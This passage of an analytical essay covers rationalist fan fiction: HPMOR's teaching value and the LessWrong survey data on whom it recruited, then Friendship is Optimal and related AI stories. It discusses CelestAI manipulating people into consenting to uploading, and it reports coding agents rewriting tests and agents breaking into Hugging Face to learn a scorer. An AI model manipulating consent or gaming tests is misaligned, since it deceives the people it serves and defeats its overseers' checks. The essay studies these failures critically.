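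Yudkowsky had supplied the parts 85 chapters earlier, in chapter 28, where Harry learns to change part of an object, Hermione makes the very strong thread, and Harry recalls an experiment with diamond rods in which a Transfigured object pulled against a weight as it shrank. The chapter also suggests that larger objects take longer to Transfigure, but that is no great obstacle here because a hundred metres of thread a hundredth of a millimetre thick has less volume than a grain of rice.

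The puzzle's ingredients may be fair, but it is harder to believe that Harry could control the thread. A reader in *harry potter and the methods of rationality*, a LessWrong discussion, objected that the slightest wind would blow it aside. Harry has to get it over 36 people's heads from several metres away, at the first attempt, without moving his wand or giving himself away by his expression. Nothing earlier in the book shows that he can aim like that.

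The exam mainly tested whether readers could remember the book and recombine what was in it, which is a real skill but a small part of reasoning well. Readers also knew that an answer existed, unlike people in real trouble. Because one good answer was enough to save Harry, the result can't show what most readers had learned.

Some readers had already set themselves a harder exercise by forecasting what would happen in the story. *Methods of Rationality predictions*, on the pseudonymous writer Gwern's website, collects forecasts that fans made while the serial was running, some of them about a superintelligent AI. Before chapter 81, for example, fans considered whether Harry would save Hermione at her trial by calling in a debt from Draco's father, by revealing who Voldemort was, or by one of several other moves. He called in the debt. Someone who attaches probabilities to enough forecasts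 like these can learn how far to trust their own confidence.

### Whether the teaching is any good

The press mostly liked HPMOR. In 2011 The Atlantic reported an uproar among fan fiction readers and quoted the novelist David Brin, who called it "subtle and dramatic and stimulating". William Baude, a law professor writing for The Washington Post, counted it among his favourite books of the millennium. Vice's David Whelan thought it brilliantly written, but wondered whether it was an academic exercise or a vehicle for a belief system. Amanda Silberling of TechCrunch found it entertaining and also "really tedious", with a know-it-all hero like the child prodigy in the sitcom *Young Sheldon*. Clearer Thinking (2015), an organisation that makes tools for better decisions, recommended it as a way to learn about rationality.

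The most thorough criticism came from su3su2u1, a pseudonymous blogger who had taught undergraduates. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review* gives the book one and a half stars out of five. It praises the action scenes and some of the clever changes to Rowling's plot, but argues that most of the explicit science is wrong.

Its main example is Harry's outburst when McGonagall turns into a cat. He protests that this violates conservation of energy, which destroys unitarity and so allows faster-than-light signals. Unitarity is the rule in quantum mechanics that the probabilities of all possible outcomes always add up to one. su3su2u1 correctly replies that energy is conserved because the laws of physics are the same at all times, and that unitarity can hold without energy conservation. For example, an atom in a changing magnetic field can gain energy while its probabilities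 still add up to one. Harry's last step is more defensible, since physicists have shown that some ways of altering quantum mechanics would permit such signals, but his argument fails because the step before it is wrong. Harry also uses the bystander effect to explain why other countries failed to help Britain against Voldemort, although that finding is about individuals in a group.

Harry is eleven and shows off, which could excuse his mistakes, but su3su2u1 argues that this makes him a terrible guide, because readers can't tell them from the lessons. Voldemort makes the problem worse, since he too sometimes speaks for the author. Yudkowsky warns in his opening note that Harry and the darker characters may give bad advice, but he also promises real science, so the warning doesn't excuse the physics errors.

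More broadly, the review criticizes Harry for solving problems by looking at things, thinking hard and knowing the answer. It also cites another blogger, nostalgebraist, who argues that expectations formed in a world without magic are worthless in a world with it, so Harry's snap judgments ought to fail much more often than they do. "Worthless" is too strong, because people, money and falling objects behave at Hogwarts much as they do elsewhere. The early chapters also contain real experiments, and most of them fail. But in chapter 28 Harry learns from the eraser only that he hasn't yet thought hard enough, and he does less and less research as the plot takes over. When his guesses succeed, it is because Yudkowsky decided they would, so their success is the kind of fictional evidence Yudkowsky had warned against in 2007.

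Defenders answer that Harry's arrogance is deliberate and that he suffers for it. In *Chapter 8* (2019), an episode of the chapter-by-chapter podcast We Want MoR, the hosts wondered whether listeners were supposed to like this Harry or hate him, and a listener replied that his arrogance is a flaw he has yet to recognise. Much in the text supports this. Harry spends most of a year trusting the man who will murder his best friend, and by chapter 109 he admits that he has "mostly shown himself so far to be an idiot".

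su3su2u1 accepts that Harry makes mistakes but says that nothing he does has lasting consequences. McGonagall locks his Time-Turner, and he pays another student to carry messages back in time. He takes on a crushing debt to Draco's father, which is cancelled after Hermione dies. Then Hermione comes back, and Voldemort does most of the work. These are fair hits, and a reader could easily conclude that a clever person can always find a way out. The exception is the night of the final exam, when Draco's father is one of the 36 masked men. Harry kills him along with the others, and nobody brings him back.

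## Whether the Harry Potter story recruited people (2011–2026)

About a quarter of the people who answer LessWrong's surveys say they found the site through HPMOR, far more than for any other work of fiction. The figure shows that many users read the story before they found LessWrong, but it is much weaker evidence that they would not have come to the site otherwise. Admirers of HPMOR nevertheless often cite the figure as proof that the story brought people in.

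### The quarter

LessWrong users first surveyed one another in 2009, when 166 people took part. The results from 2011 onwards include the number of respondents who came to the site through the Harry Potter story.

| Survey | Responses | Came through HPMOR | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 196 | 18.0% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 262 | 22.1% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 400 | 24.4% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 385 | 25.6% |
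| 2016 | 3,083 | 542 | 26.4% |
| 2022 | 186 | 51 | 28.8% |

The often-quoted figure of one quarter is for 2013. Up to 2014, the percentages are shares of almost everyone who took the survey. The 2016 and 2022 percentages are shares of the people who answered this question, about 2,050 in 2016 and 177 in 2022.

Most of the steady rise came from the oldest members drifting away, not from the story attracting a larger share of newcomers every year. In 2011, 302 respondents had been around since the days of Overcoming Bias, before Yudkowsky began HPMOR, so the story can't have referred them. That group shrank from 28% of the answers in 2011 to 8% in 2016. Without these early members, the story's share is about 25% in 2011, 28% in 2012, 30% in 2014, 29% in 2016 and 32% in 2022. The last figure comes from so few people that it could easily be seven points too high or too low. So HPMOR probably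 brought in between a quarter and a third of later arrivals throughout, including the years after it ended. By the time of *2022 Survey Results*, the story had been complete for seven years, and about half of the respondents had been in the community for five years or less.

Far fewer survey respondents said they had found the site through the community's other fiction than through HPMOR. In *2014 Survey Results*, 17 people said another story had led them there, compared with 385 for HPMOR. In 2016, the counts were 14 and 542.

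Readers also went from LessWrong to the story. According to *2012 Survey Results*, 659 people had read every chapter published so far and another 190 had started, but only 262 had come to LessWrong through the story. At least two thirds of its readers on the site had therefore arrived some other way. The post urged the 18.5% who had never opened HPMOR to try it, and told the 8.4% who had never heard of the Sequences that the man who wrote HPMOR had also written them.

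All of these surveys depended on volunteers. The organiser of the 2012 survey knew people who had more or less built their lives around the community but never filled it in, while about half of those who did fill it in had never posted anything. Turnout also depends on where the organiser advertises. Screwtape (2024), in *2023 Survey Results*, described advertising that year's survey in one place at a time and watching how many responses came in over the next day or two. Advertising on a forum for HPMOR fans would bring in more responses from people who had found the community through HPMOR.

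The answers also leave out the earlier steps that led people to LessWrong. A LessWrong user who looked at the 2011 results complained that nearly half of the respondents had named either Overcoming Bias or HPMOR, when the interesting question was how they had found those. Someone who read HPMOR because a friend on LessWrong kept talking about it could truthfully choose either the friend or the story.

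### What the newcomers were like

Gwern, whose website hosts the fans' plot predictions, had long wondered whether HPMOR was a waste of time as a way to build the community. He used the 2012 data to compare the people HPMOR had referred with everyone else.

| | Came through HPMOR | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 24.5 | 28.7 |
| Students | 52% | 37% |
| Average income | $33,948 | $54,427 |
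| Average IQ, self-reported | 139.1 | 138.1 |
| Average IQ, online test | 125.6 | 125.8 |

The newcomers were younger, and the gap in income is about what one would expect from a group with more students in it. Their IQ scores were the same as everyone else's, within the range of chance. (Only a minority of respondents gave an IQ at all, and people with a high score are more likely to mention it.)

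People who came through HPMOR also had less karma, the points that users award to one another's posts and comments. Karma builds up over time, and nobody could have come through HPMOR before 2010, so Gwern divided each person's karma by their months in the community. He still judged the HPMOR group to be behind, but the evidence is thin. On the raw numbers, the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.29). It became statistically significant only when he switched to a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of a few very prolific users (*p* = 0.02). He concluded that Yudkowsky was successfully bringing in young people, but that they weren't obviously contributing much yet.

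Another user objected to comparing averages, because a handful of people write most of what matters on any site. Gwern looked at the top tenth of each group and found that the best HPMOR recruit would have come about tenth among the others, who were 3.3 times as numerous. Even if the two groups were equally good, the larger one would usually have the top scorer, and the chance that it would have all nine of the highest scorers is (3.3 ÷ 4.3)⁹, or about 9%. So the result counts slightly against the recruits, who in 2012 had been on the site for less than three years.

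The same discussion produced the closest thing to a test of whether HPMOR made anyone more rational. The 2012 survey included four questions from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. Each tested for a familiar mistake, such as ignoring the law of large numbers or letting an irrelevant third option change a choice between two others. People from the Overcoming Bias days got 74% right, people who had arrived through HPMOR got 64%, and everyone else got 66%.

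A two-point gap between groups of this size is not meaningful, so the story's recruits did about as well as other newcomers. The comparison separates people by how they found the site, and most of the other newcomers had also read the story, so it can't show whether the story teaches anything. Measuring the story's effect on judgment would require comparing readers with similar people who had never read it, preferably testing both groups before and after.

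The story seems to have played a smaller part in recruiting effective altruists. In the summer of 2015, members of an effective altruism Facebook group messaged about 371 people who had just joined and asked how they had heard of the movement. Of the 216 who replied, 28% named a friend. Only 12%, or about 26 people, gave an answer in the category that combined HPMOR with LessWrong, Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander's blog and two institutes.

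### Printed copies for olympiad winners

People who believed the book worked began to give it away. The largest effort was in Russia, where Mikhail Samin raised money from 7,278 backers to print about 21,000 sets of a translation. That is nearly three sets per backer, so many were presumably meant for other people. About 1,500 sets went to winners of school olympiads, the national competitions in mathematics and other subjects that select the country's strongest pupils.

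The number of backers mostly measures how much existing fans loved the book, since few people pay for a printed copy of a very long novel that is free online unless they already know they like it. The olympiad winners could be better evidence because they received the book as a prize and didn't go looking for it. But some may not have read it, since HPMOR takes about 44 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A high rating from a winner who finished it wouldn't prove much about recruitment either, because those who gave up early are less likely to send in a rating, and plenty of people enjoy a novel without changing their plans.

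In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which directs effective altruists' donations to work on the far future, recommended $28,000 for a similar project to give printed copies to contestants at international mathematical olympiads. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the decision, argued that many of the best people working on the long-term future, including some of those choosing the grants, had come into the community through HPMOR. He also thought that the book taught a scientific way of thinking unusually well, and that young mathematicians were especially likely to put it to use.

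The grant caused an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. The roughly 650 planned copies cost about $43 each, and anyone could read the whole text online for free. Harry Potter fan fiction also looked like a strange purchase for a charitable fund, especially when there were ordinary books about effective altruism or AI risk.

The price is the weakest of these objections. A funder who would pay $28,000 to bring one gifted mathematician into AI safety needs only one of the 650 to come because of the book. Putting a text online for free doesn't much help if the person has never heard of it. A sixteen-year-old is also probably more likely to read a story about a wizard school than an introduction to charity evaluation.

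A larger problem with Habryka's main evidence is that he and his colleagues could see the readers who had joined, but not those who had read the book and lost interest. Even if only one reader in ten thousand later does important work on AI, a fund manager in that field will know several of them. Some of the people judging the book were also among its successes, which made them especially unlikely to underrate it.

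### The survey of 2020

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of work on AI risk and effective altruism, surveyed a more select group between September and November 2020. It invited people whom its staff and advisers expected to do a great deal of good, most of them in or near longtermist work, which aims to improve the far future. The 217 respondents described how they had come to this work, named the factors that had mattered most, and then rated how much each of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places had helped or hindered them.

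Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* puts Yudkowsky's works in the small top group of influences that did well however the survey measured them. That group also included Nick Bostrom's and Peter Singer's writings and organisations such as 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. LessWrong and CFAR were in a second group that did well on some measures and less well on others.

This is impressive for one writer, but it doesn't measure HPMOR's influence separately. Respondents rated all of Yudkowsky's published writing together, including the Sequences, while LessWrong had its own rating. Someone who loved the essays but disliked HPMOR would still have raised his score. When everyone's ratings were added up, no influence, including Yudkowsky's writing, received as much as 10% of the total.

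The survey's section on first contact does treat HPMOR as a separate route. Rose read and labelled each respondent's account of how they first encountered effective altruism or related ideas. A somewhat larger proportion had come through LessWrong and HPMOR than in a much bigger survey of effective altruists the same year. But the labels required judgment. If a friend had casually recommended HPMOR and the respondent had loved it and then spent months on LessWrong, Open Philanthropy credited the story, on the grounds that any friend could have recommended it while "HPMOR has to be HPMOR". Rose admitted that this rule might be inconsistent. It also favours books over friends, and 79 of the 217 first encounters involved another person in some way.

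Prompting also affected the answers. Respondents first listed what had mattered most in their lives without any suggestions, and later saw the list of 34. In a sample of 50, about a fifth then ranked something from the list above an organisation, work or meeting place they had named themselves a few pages earlier. Open Philanthropy suspected that some people, when asked whether something had helped them, answered whether they liked it instead. The survey also wasn't anonymous, and many respondents might someday ask the funder running it for money.

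Rose classed ten of the 34 influences as rationalist or close to it. Respondents were more likely to say that they disliked these ten than the others, and more likely to say that these had done harm, although some of the ten did very well. This is notable because the respondents had stayed in the field. Anyone whom HPMOR or LessWrong had put off completely was very unlikely to be working in it ten years later, and so to be invited to take the survey. As Rose says, the survey is largely a collection of success stories. It can show that some members had mixed feelings, but not how many potential members left.

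On average, respondents had first heard of these ideas at 20 and thought 16 would have been the best age. They were glad they had come, though, and people who are glad of something often wish it had happened sooner. The survey gives no reason to think that the average sixteen-year-old would feel the same, which limits its support for giving books to teenagers.

### Who would have come anyway

To say that HPMOR recruited somebody is to say that they would not have come without it, or at least not until much later. If the numbers were available, the sum would be simple:

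net gain = arrivals through the story × (1 − share who would have come anyway) − people it put off who would otherwise have come

The surveys supply only the first number, so the same answers could reflect very different net gains. If three quarters of the 400 people from 2013 would have found LessWrong another way, and the story scared off 60 who would otherwise have joined, the net gain was 40. If only a quarter would have come anyway and the story scared off nobody, the net gain was 300.

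The share who would have come anyway was probably fairly high, since the people most likely to enjoy HPMOR were also the most likely to find LessWrong on their own. Of Open Philanthropy's 217 respondents, 13 mentioned that they had discovered two parts of this world separately, such as LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and learned only later that the two were connected. These people would still have arrived through one if they had missed the other. Rose guessed that the true number was a good deal higher, because nobody had asked respondents about this.

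On this account the story mostly selected people, by appealing to readers who already had the right tastes and helping them find others like them. The alternative is that it persuaded readers to care about death, evidence or AI in a way they had not before. Gwern's figures fit selection slightly better, since the recruits were so close to existing members in measured ability, and reading a novel would not have raised their IQs to 139. But the two explanations are compatible, and the story could matter even if it only selected people. A teenager in a small town who would love LessWrong can't join it without hearing of it. HPMOR may only have led that teenager to join earlier, but joining at 16 instead of 23 can decide what someone studies at university.

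Only a comparison with similar people who weren't given the story can separate these possibilities. Users of LessWrong have argued about whether to feature HPMOR on the front page, and one rightly proposed sorting new visitors by how seeing it there would affect them. The site could easily have made the comparison by showing the story to a random half of new visitors and counting how many in each half were still reading the site a year later. The counts would have reflected the people the story put off as well as those it attracted, but only among people who had already reached the site.

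The olympiads offer a better test because the pupils don't seek out the book. An organiser with fewer copies than winners could draw lots to decide who gets one, then check some years later how many in each group had taken up AI safety or joined the community. Where every medallist has already received a copy, the nearest substitute is to compare those who just won a medal with those who just missed one, since a point or two on an exam makes little difference to a person's interests.

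Even a fair lottery would need a lot of pupils, because so few people take up AI safety. If 1% of winners would do so without the book, giving it to a random half of the 1,500 Russian winners would have let the organisers be reasonably confident of detecting a rise to 3%. Detecting a rise to 2%, still a doubling, would have taken about 2,300 pupils in each group.

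## Friendship is Optimal and the literal pursuit of a goal (2012)

HPMOR has no AI in its plot, but *Friendship is Optimal*, a much shorter piece of fan fiction, is almost entirely about AI. Another LessWrong user, under the pseudonym Iceman, wrote it while HPMOR was still running. He shared a draft on the site and asked for comments. On 13 November 2012 he submitted the edited story to FIMFiction, the My Little Pony archive, which published it in instalments from the next day. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of plot devices, he wrote it partly to draw attention to AI research and safety.

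In the story, the toy company Hasbro wants an online game for the cartoon's many adult fans. It hires Hofvarpnir Studios, whose head, Hanna, is one of the world's leading AI experts. The studio had switched off Loki, an AI she built for an earlier game, when it showed signs of wanting to take over the world. For the new game, she builds CelestAI, who appears to players as Princess Celestia, a pony from the cartoon. Hanna gives her a single goal, to satisfy human values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI soon invents uploading, which destroys the human body and lets the person live on as a pony in the game's world, Equestria. Within a few decades nearly everyone has agreed to be uploaded, and humanity is extinct on Earth.

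### What the limits leave open

Hanna's goal is much better than the laws in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, because it refers to whatever each person values. Hanna also requires CelestAI to get spoken or written permission before uploading someone or altering their mind, and forbids her to coerce anyone. A fixed definition of "human" determines whose values count.

An optimizer can handle any limit of this kind in the same way:

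1. Rank the possible actions by how much they raise the score.
2. Cross out the ones that the limit forbids.
3. Take the best of the rest.

A limit changes only the second step. The forbidden action would still have scored well, so the action chosen is often the permitted one most like it.

Lars, who cares mainly about money and status, doesn't want to become a pony. CelestAI can't upload him without his permission, but she can change his circumstances. His money buys less and less as other people leave for Equestria. She forces him to talk to her at an upload centre, where he gets drunk on a single virtual beer, apparently because she has injected alcohol into his blood, and then agrees. The rule requires his permission, but he need not be sober or understand what he is agreeing to. According to TV Tropes, when he accuses her of coercion, she explains that arranging events doesn't count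 as coercion under the definition in her programming.

She treats the rule about changing minds the same way. Lars spends a miserable first month as a pony, then learns that she could have altered him to enjoy it. He asks why she didn't make him want to be altered. She stares at him until he realises that the miserable month was meant to do that.

CelestAI uses flattery and romance with David, a lonely student. She persuades him that women at college chase "alpha bad boys", which may or may not be true. In the game he stands up for Butterscotch, a pony whom others keep bullying, and falls in love with her. After he uploads, CelestAI gives Butterscotch a full mind of her own and removes the constant bullying from her past. The bullying had presumably been there so that David could stop it.

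CelestAI wants more computing power, and Hanna's definition of "human", applied literally, lets her build it from the planets of any species that doesn't fit. One alien species happens to fit Hanna's wording, though few people would call it human, so she uploads it. She turns the other species and their worlds into hardware, as she has already done with the Earth and every animal left on it.

CelestAI also stops anyone from building a rival. She destroys an AI that was about to release a plague that would freeze every human face into a smile. She deletes Hanna's research wherever she finds it online, and persuades the programmers who understand it to upload. This protects people from far worse AIs, but it also prevents anyone from building one better than CelestAI.

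### Consent in numbers

CelestAI can measure satisfaction exactly. David compares the points the game has awarded him and wonders whether an insight of his was really four times as good as sex. The same kind of scoring, with invented numbers, shows why the permission rule fails. Suppose CelestAI scores a person's life at 40 if she leaves them alone and at 100 if they upload. They accept 30% of the time if she makes an honest offer, and 95% of the time if she first arranges their circumstances.

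| What CelestAI does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 40 |
| Makes an honest offer | 0.30 × 100 + 0.70 × 40 = 58 |
| Arranges their circumstances, then makes the offer | 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 40 = 97 |
| Uploads them without asking | 100, but forbidden |

Arranging scores 39 points higher under the goal, and the permission rule lowers CelestAI's total by only three. The exact numbers don't matter much, because as long as she scores an upload above an ordinary life, anything that makes a person more likely to agree raises the total.

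She also has little reason to be gentle. If arranging somebody's circumstances ruins their life outside, making it worth 0 instead of 40, the expected score only drops from 97 to 95. Nearly all the harm falls on the people who refuse, and they are too few to change her decision.

Hanna could add a penalty for manipulation, which would have to exceed 39 points. The penalty would have to be larger if the life on offer were longer. If an upload were worth 1,000, because people in Equestria never age, the honest offer would score 328 and the arranged one 952, so the penalty would have to exceed 624.

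It would work better to score an honest offer at 100 whether the person accepts or refuses, so that arranging the answer would be worth less. But CelestAI would no longer care whether anyone accepted. She could put the question badly to a dying man who would have loved to go, and still get the full score.

### A hundred and seven precautions

Yudkowsky's "Failed Utopia #4-2", a short story from January 2009, has an AI with nearly the opposite limits. It has to avoid lying, arranging people's lives and tampering with their minds, but it doesn't have to ask permission.

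Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell. He is young again, a fingertip he lost long ago is back, and his wedding ring is gone. A beautiful woman, who says she was born five minutes ago, is with him, and so is the AI, which looks like a withered old person. The AI's maker wanted people to be happy and gave it 107 precautions to follow. It has ended ageing, made lethal violence impossible, and provided a warm place where food is easy to find. It has also concluded that men and women can't make each other as happy as partners designed for them could, so it has moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and created new partners for both.

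Stephen tells the AI that he doesn't want this. It replies that it can predict all his arguments and knows exactly how people would have wished it to be programmed, but adds, "I was not programmed to care". One of the precautions makes it shut down once 90% of humanity has asked for its death. The count is at 89.8% and passes the threshold while they talk. The AI vanishes, and Stephen walks out onto Mars and sees the Earth as a blue spark in the sky.

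The AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" delivers nearly everything its maker asked for, and its off switch works, though too late to undo anything. *Friendship is Optimal* shows that the obvious 108th precaution to add to the maker's list, requiring the AI to ask first, would achieve little on its own. CelestAI would have asked Stephen, but only after making sure he was unhappy enough at home to say yes.

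Some readers thought that Mars sounded fine. One called it an enormous improvement on the present, and another said he would probably choose it over leaving the world as it is. A critic objected that the story treats women purely as romantic partners, since even a five-year-old would ask about friends who are girls. A defender answered that an AI that gets things almost right would miss exactly this kind of thing. That excuses the AI, but not quite Stephen. He has just lost every woman he knows, and asks only about his wife. (He is in shock, and the scene lasts perhaps ten minutes.)

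### Heaven or horror

Readers of *Friendship is Optimal* split in a similar way. TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal* notes that some needed to be told the story was cosmic horror, not wish fulfilment. *Varieties of Doom* calls it nominally a horror story whose main effect is to make readers want "pony heaven". *my favorite depiction of utopia*, a post asking what a good future with AI would look like, lists the story and "Failed Utopia #4-2" among helpful depictions of "utopian (or utopia-adjacent)" worlds.

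Equestria has obvious attractions. People there are healthy and don't age, and pain is rare and mild. They still enjoy eating and sex, and those who like learning can study magic from the beginning. CelestAI lets someone die if they ask to and she is convinced that it would satisfy their values, which Prime Intellect would never do. Each person lives in a "shard", a part of Equestria that she has designed around them, so people with incompatible tastes don't have to compromise.

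Some of the horror also comes from the shards. CelestAI fills them with ponies who are real people, created to be somebody's friends and lovers. *Varieties of Doom* suggests that she does this because people would resent spending eternity beside someone better than them at everything, and that a new social circle helps them forget her. A 2016 post, also titled *Friendship is Optimal*, on a forum for the Eldraeverse science fiction series objects that she makes these people without first checking whether the values they serve are sane or ethical. If someone's values are cruel, that could be very bad for the friends.

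Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the ending with. The Eldraeverse post, despite its complaints, says that humanity got "absurdly" lucky, because most attempts to build a godlike AI would leave no humans at all. In a LessWrong comment collected in *All of iceman's Comments + Replies*, Iceman joked that people were more likely to build CelestAI than a paperclip maximizer. A user replied that CelestAI "would be a relatively good outcome as possibilities go". Someone who says this may still think the ending is terrible compared with what Hanna could have built.

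Readers also notice different parts of the story. Somebody who imagines life as a pony sees only what the ponies see, and the ponies will probably never learn about the destroyed civilisations. Many admirers would presumably object to those deaths if asked, so their enthusiasm doesn't prove that their values differ from those of horrified readers.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone kept the whole plot in mind. Some readers think that an upload is only a copy and that the original person dies. Some care whether their friends chose them, or how they came to agree to uploading, while others care only that life afterwards is good. Asking the ponies can't settle this, because CelestAI has helped shape what they now want. The same problem came up in the comments on "Failed Utopia #4-2", where a reader proposed wishing for a future in which he wouldn't regret the wish. Others pointed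 out that the AI could remove his capacity for regret.

A private world can satisfy a taste for solitude or for parties, but not a wish about anything outside it. Someone who wants the aliens to live wants more than to believe that they do. Surely at least some of the people CelestAI uploads would want this, and that doesn't stop her. So either she gives such wishes very little weight, or she counts a value as satisfied when the person feels satisfied.

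### A first story about AI risk

The story's supporters often saw it as something to give newcomers. In a LessWrong discussion about how to explain AI risk to outsiders, one user praised it for having the right mix of "almost right". Another user, who was compiling a reading list, worried that readers who weren't My Little Pony fans would miss what makes such a future inspiring. The first user answered that Iceman had written it for a general audience, and that ponies are strange enough to feel like someone else's wish fulfilment. That strangeness should have helped readers keep a critical distance, but some evidently didn't and needed the horror explained to them.

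*Friendship is Optimal* corrects newcomers' common assumption that a dangerous AI must hate or misunderstand people. CelestAI doesn't hate people, and she understands human morality well enough to argue that her actions satisfy it. But a newcomer could conclude that an AI with a slightly wrong goal would still be wonderful to live with, which is a much less useful lesson.

There is little evidence of how many people the story introduced to AI risk. Very few respondents to LessWrong's surveys had found the site through any story other than HPMOR, though readers on FIMFiction could have learned about AI risk without ever visiting LessWrong. Iceman let others use his setting, and some readers wrote a large number of stories that they called the Optimalverse. The TV Tropes page *Friendship Is Optimal* describes one of these, Defoloce's *Always Say No*, in which a former soldier helps CelestAI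 reach the last people willing to upload after civilisation has collapsed. Skyros (2015) wrote *Veritas Vos Liberabit*, about a man who worries that Hanna's studio is building a general AI. At one count it had 2,625 views and 110 comments, which is a respectable audience for a sequel by a different writer, though small for an outreach campaign.

### Whether anything looks like CelestAI

The post *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) appeared on FIMFiction in November 2023, on the story's eleventh anniversary. It argues that the story belongs to a tradition, associated with MIRI, that expected AI systems to be optimizers with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The post says that no such system exists, citing AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, the GPT language models, and AutoGPT, a program that prompts a language model to plan and carry out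 a series of steps. It concludes, "Nothing looks like CelestAI!" According to *Varieties of Doom*, the post was Iceman's own retraction of the story as a prediction, and the retraction was premature.

Iceman is still right about how companies build these systems. Nobody wrote a formula for good outcomes into the AI agents of 2026. Companies train a language model on enormous amounts of text and then adjust it by rewarding the behaviour they want. The reward is a number, but the trained model doesn't have to calculate or pursue it. AlphaGo is a weaker example because it does choose moves by estimating its chance of winning, though its score covers only the game.

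His claim that none of these systems are agents is out of date. Companies now sell AI agents that accept a goal in ordinary words, plan how to reach it, use other software and work for hours. They usually interpret a request sensibly, as CelestAI's critics would want, but they can pursue a score in ways nobody intended. Coding agents have sometimes passed a test by rewriting it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, according to the evaluation group METR.

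The post also says that no real system decides to improve itself because that would serve its goal. Iceman similarly wrote on LessWrong that deep learning systems don't look as if they will suddenly and rapidly improve themselves. The user jimrandomh replied that such improvement couldn't begin until AI systems could develop their own code without a skilled human programmer, so its absence proved little. That was a good answer at the time, and it made the prediction easier to test. AI agents now write much of the code at the companies that make them, though under human supervision. They do it because people assign them the work, whereas CelestAI improves itself to serve its goal.

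Iceman also had a more general rule, borrowed from computer security, that nobody should believe in a danger until someone can demonstrate an example. One reply pointed out that cryptographers were already holding conferences on quantum code-breaking in 2006, when the best demonstration had factored 15 into 3 × 5. A demonstration is excellent evidence that a danger is real, but waiting for one is risky if the defence takes years to build. As of 2026, there are demonstrations of agents chasing a score, but none of an AI that reorganises the world around one fixed goal.

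*Varieties of Doom* reports another argument from the retraction, that language models learn human values from text. CelestAI knows what people value better than they do, so that knowledge alone wouldn't have changed the story, but today's models often seem to act on human values too.

The worked example about consent doesn't depend on a utility function. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on whether customers renew their subscriptions. The chatbot tries many replies, and the training strengthens those followed by a renewal. If making customers feel lonely gets more of them to renew, the chatbot will learn to do it, even though it has no number representing anyone's welfare and every customer clicked "I agree".

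## Novels and serials by other community writers (2010–2026)

HPMOR soon had imitators. In 2010, the year it began, a LessWrong user called Alicorn started *Luminosity*, a retelling of Stephenie Meyer's vampire romance *Twilight*. Its heroine, Bella Swan, uses methods from a series of LessWrong posts about self-knowledge that Alicorn was writing at the time. She studies her own mind rather than experimenting on magic as Harry does. She keeps notebooks and asks herself what she wants, what she has, and how to use the second to get the first. When she learns that vampires never age, she sees vampirism as a cure for death that almost nobody is getting. But a new vampire spends days in agony and then craves human blood, so handing out the cure widely could kill many people.

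Later writers borrowed other worlds or invented their own, and several built their plots around an AI or something equally powerful.

### A small chance of losing everyone

Alexander Wales's *The Metropolitan Man* (2014) is a Superman story set in Metropolis in 1934. Lex Luthor, the villain of the comics, sees that Superman could kill everyone on Earth and that nobody could stop him. Superman has so far only rescued people, but Luthor thinks this is weak evidence of how Superman will act for the rest of his life, and starts looking for a way to kill him.

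Some invented numbers show why this is hard to dismiss. About two billion people were alive in 1934. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that Superman will someday kill them all, the expected loss is two million lives, far more than the roughly 180,000 he would save by rescuing ten people a day for fifty years. Prime Intellect reasoned the same way about the aliens it shut down.

But trying to kill Superman is also risky. If the attempt fails one time in ten, and one failure in twenty turns him against humanity, the risk is one in 200, five times the danger Luthor wanted to remove. His argument works only if he is very sure of his weapon or thinks Superman was quite likely to turn anyway. An essay could make both calculations, but in fiction Wales can also make Superman a decent person and tell part of the story through the reporter Lois Lane, so that readers feel what it would mean to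 kill someone for what he might do.

Scott Alexander's *Unsong*, serialised from December 2015 to May 2017, puts a runaway technology into a world of Jewish mysticism. In 1968 the Apollo 8 spacecraft cracks the crystal sphere around the world, and physics begins to give way to kabbalah. Certain Names of God now work as spells. Companies copyright them and hire people to read out possible Names all day, because a Name works only for a speaker with a soul. One of these workers, Aaron, stumbles on a Name that gives an object a soul. He and his friend Ana use it on a laptop, which could try Names far faster than any person, and each new Name might bring more power. This is the idea of a rapidly self-improving AI, in a form that readers won't have argued about before.

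*Unsong* is also about why God allows evil, a question Alexander had already answered in a dialogue, "Answer to Job". In it, God first makes a perfect world. A second identical one would add nothing, so He then makes every different world in which good outweighs evil, including some, like Job's, in which it barely does. Anyone who thinks two identical happy lives are better than one will disagree that a second copy adds nothing. The dialogue is short enough to pass for a clever joke, but the novel includes a broadcast from Hell, which makes the reader consider whether the answer would satisfy anyone there.

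### Readers who look for loopholes

Many of these serials found their readers through r/rational, the genre's forum on Reddit. A writer or fan posts a link to each new chapter, and readers argue about it in the comments. The forum has also run regular threads for recommendations, for building imaginary worlds, and for "munchkinry", a term from role-playing games for getting every possible advantage from the rules. In the munchkinry threads, members describe a magical power and others work out how to use it to get rich or conquer a country.

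This is good practice for thinking about literal optimization, because the player treats the rules exactly as CelestAI treats Hanna's. It also helps authors of serials improve their stories as they write. If somebody finds an exploit in chapter ten, the author can close it in chapter eleven, let a character use it, or explain why nobody has. However, this often adds a good deal of explanation that later readers never asked for.

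A large readership is also harder to surprise. If 500 people read a chapter closely and each has a 1% chance of solving its mystery, the chance that at least one does is over 99%, and that person will probably post the answer. A serial author who gives readers enough clues to solve the mystery therefore needs endings that still work for readers who already know them. HPMOR's final exam even made the readers' answer part of the story.

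### One robot with several minds

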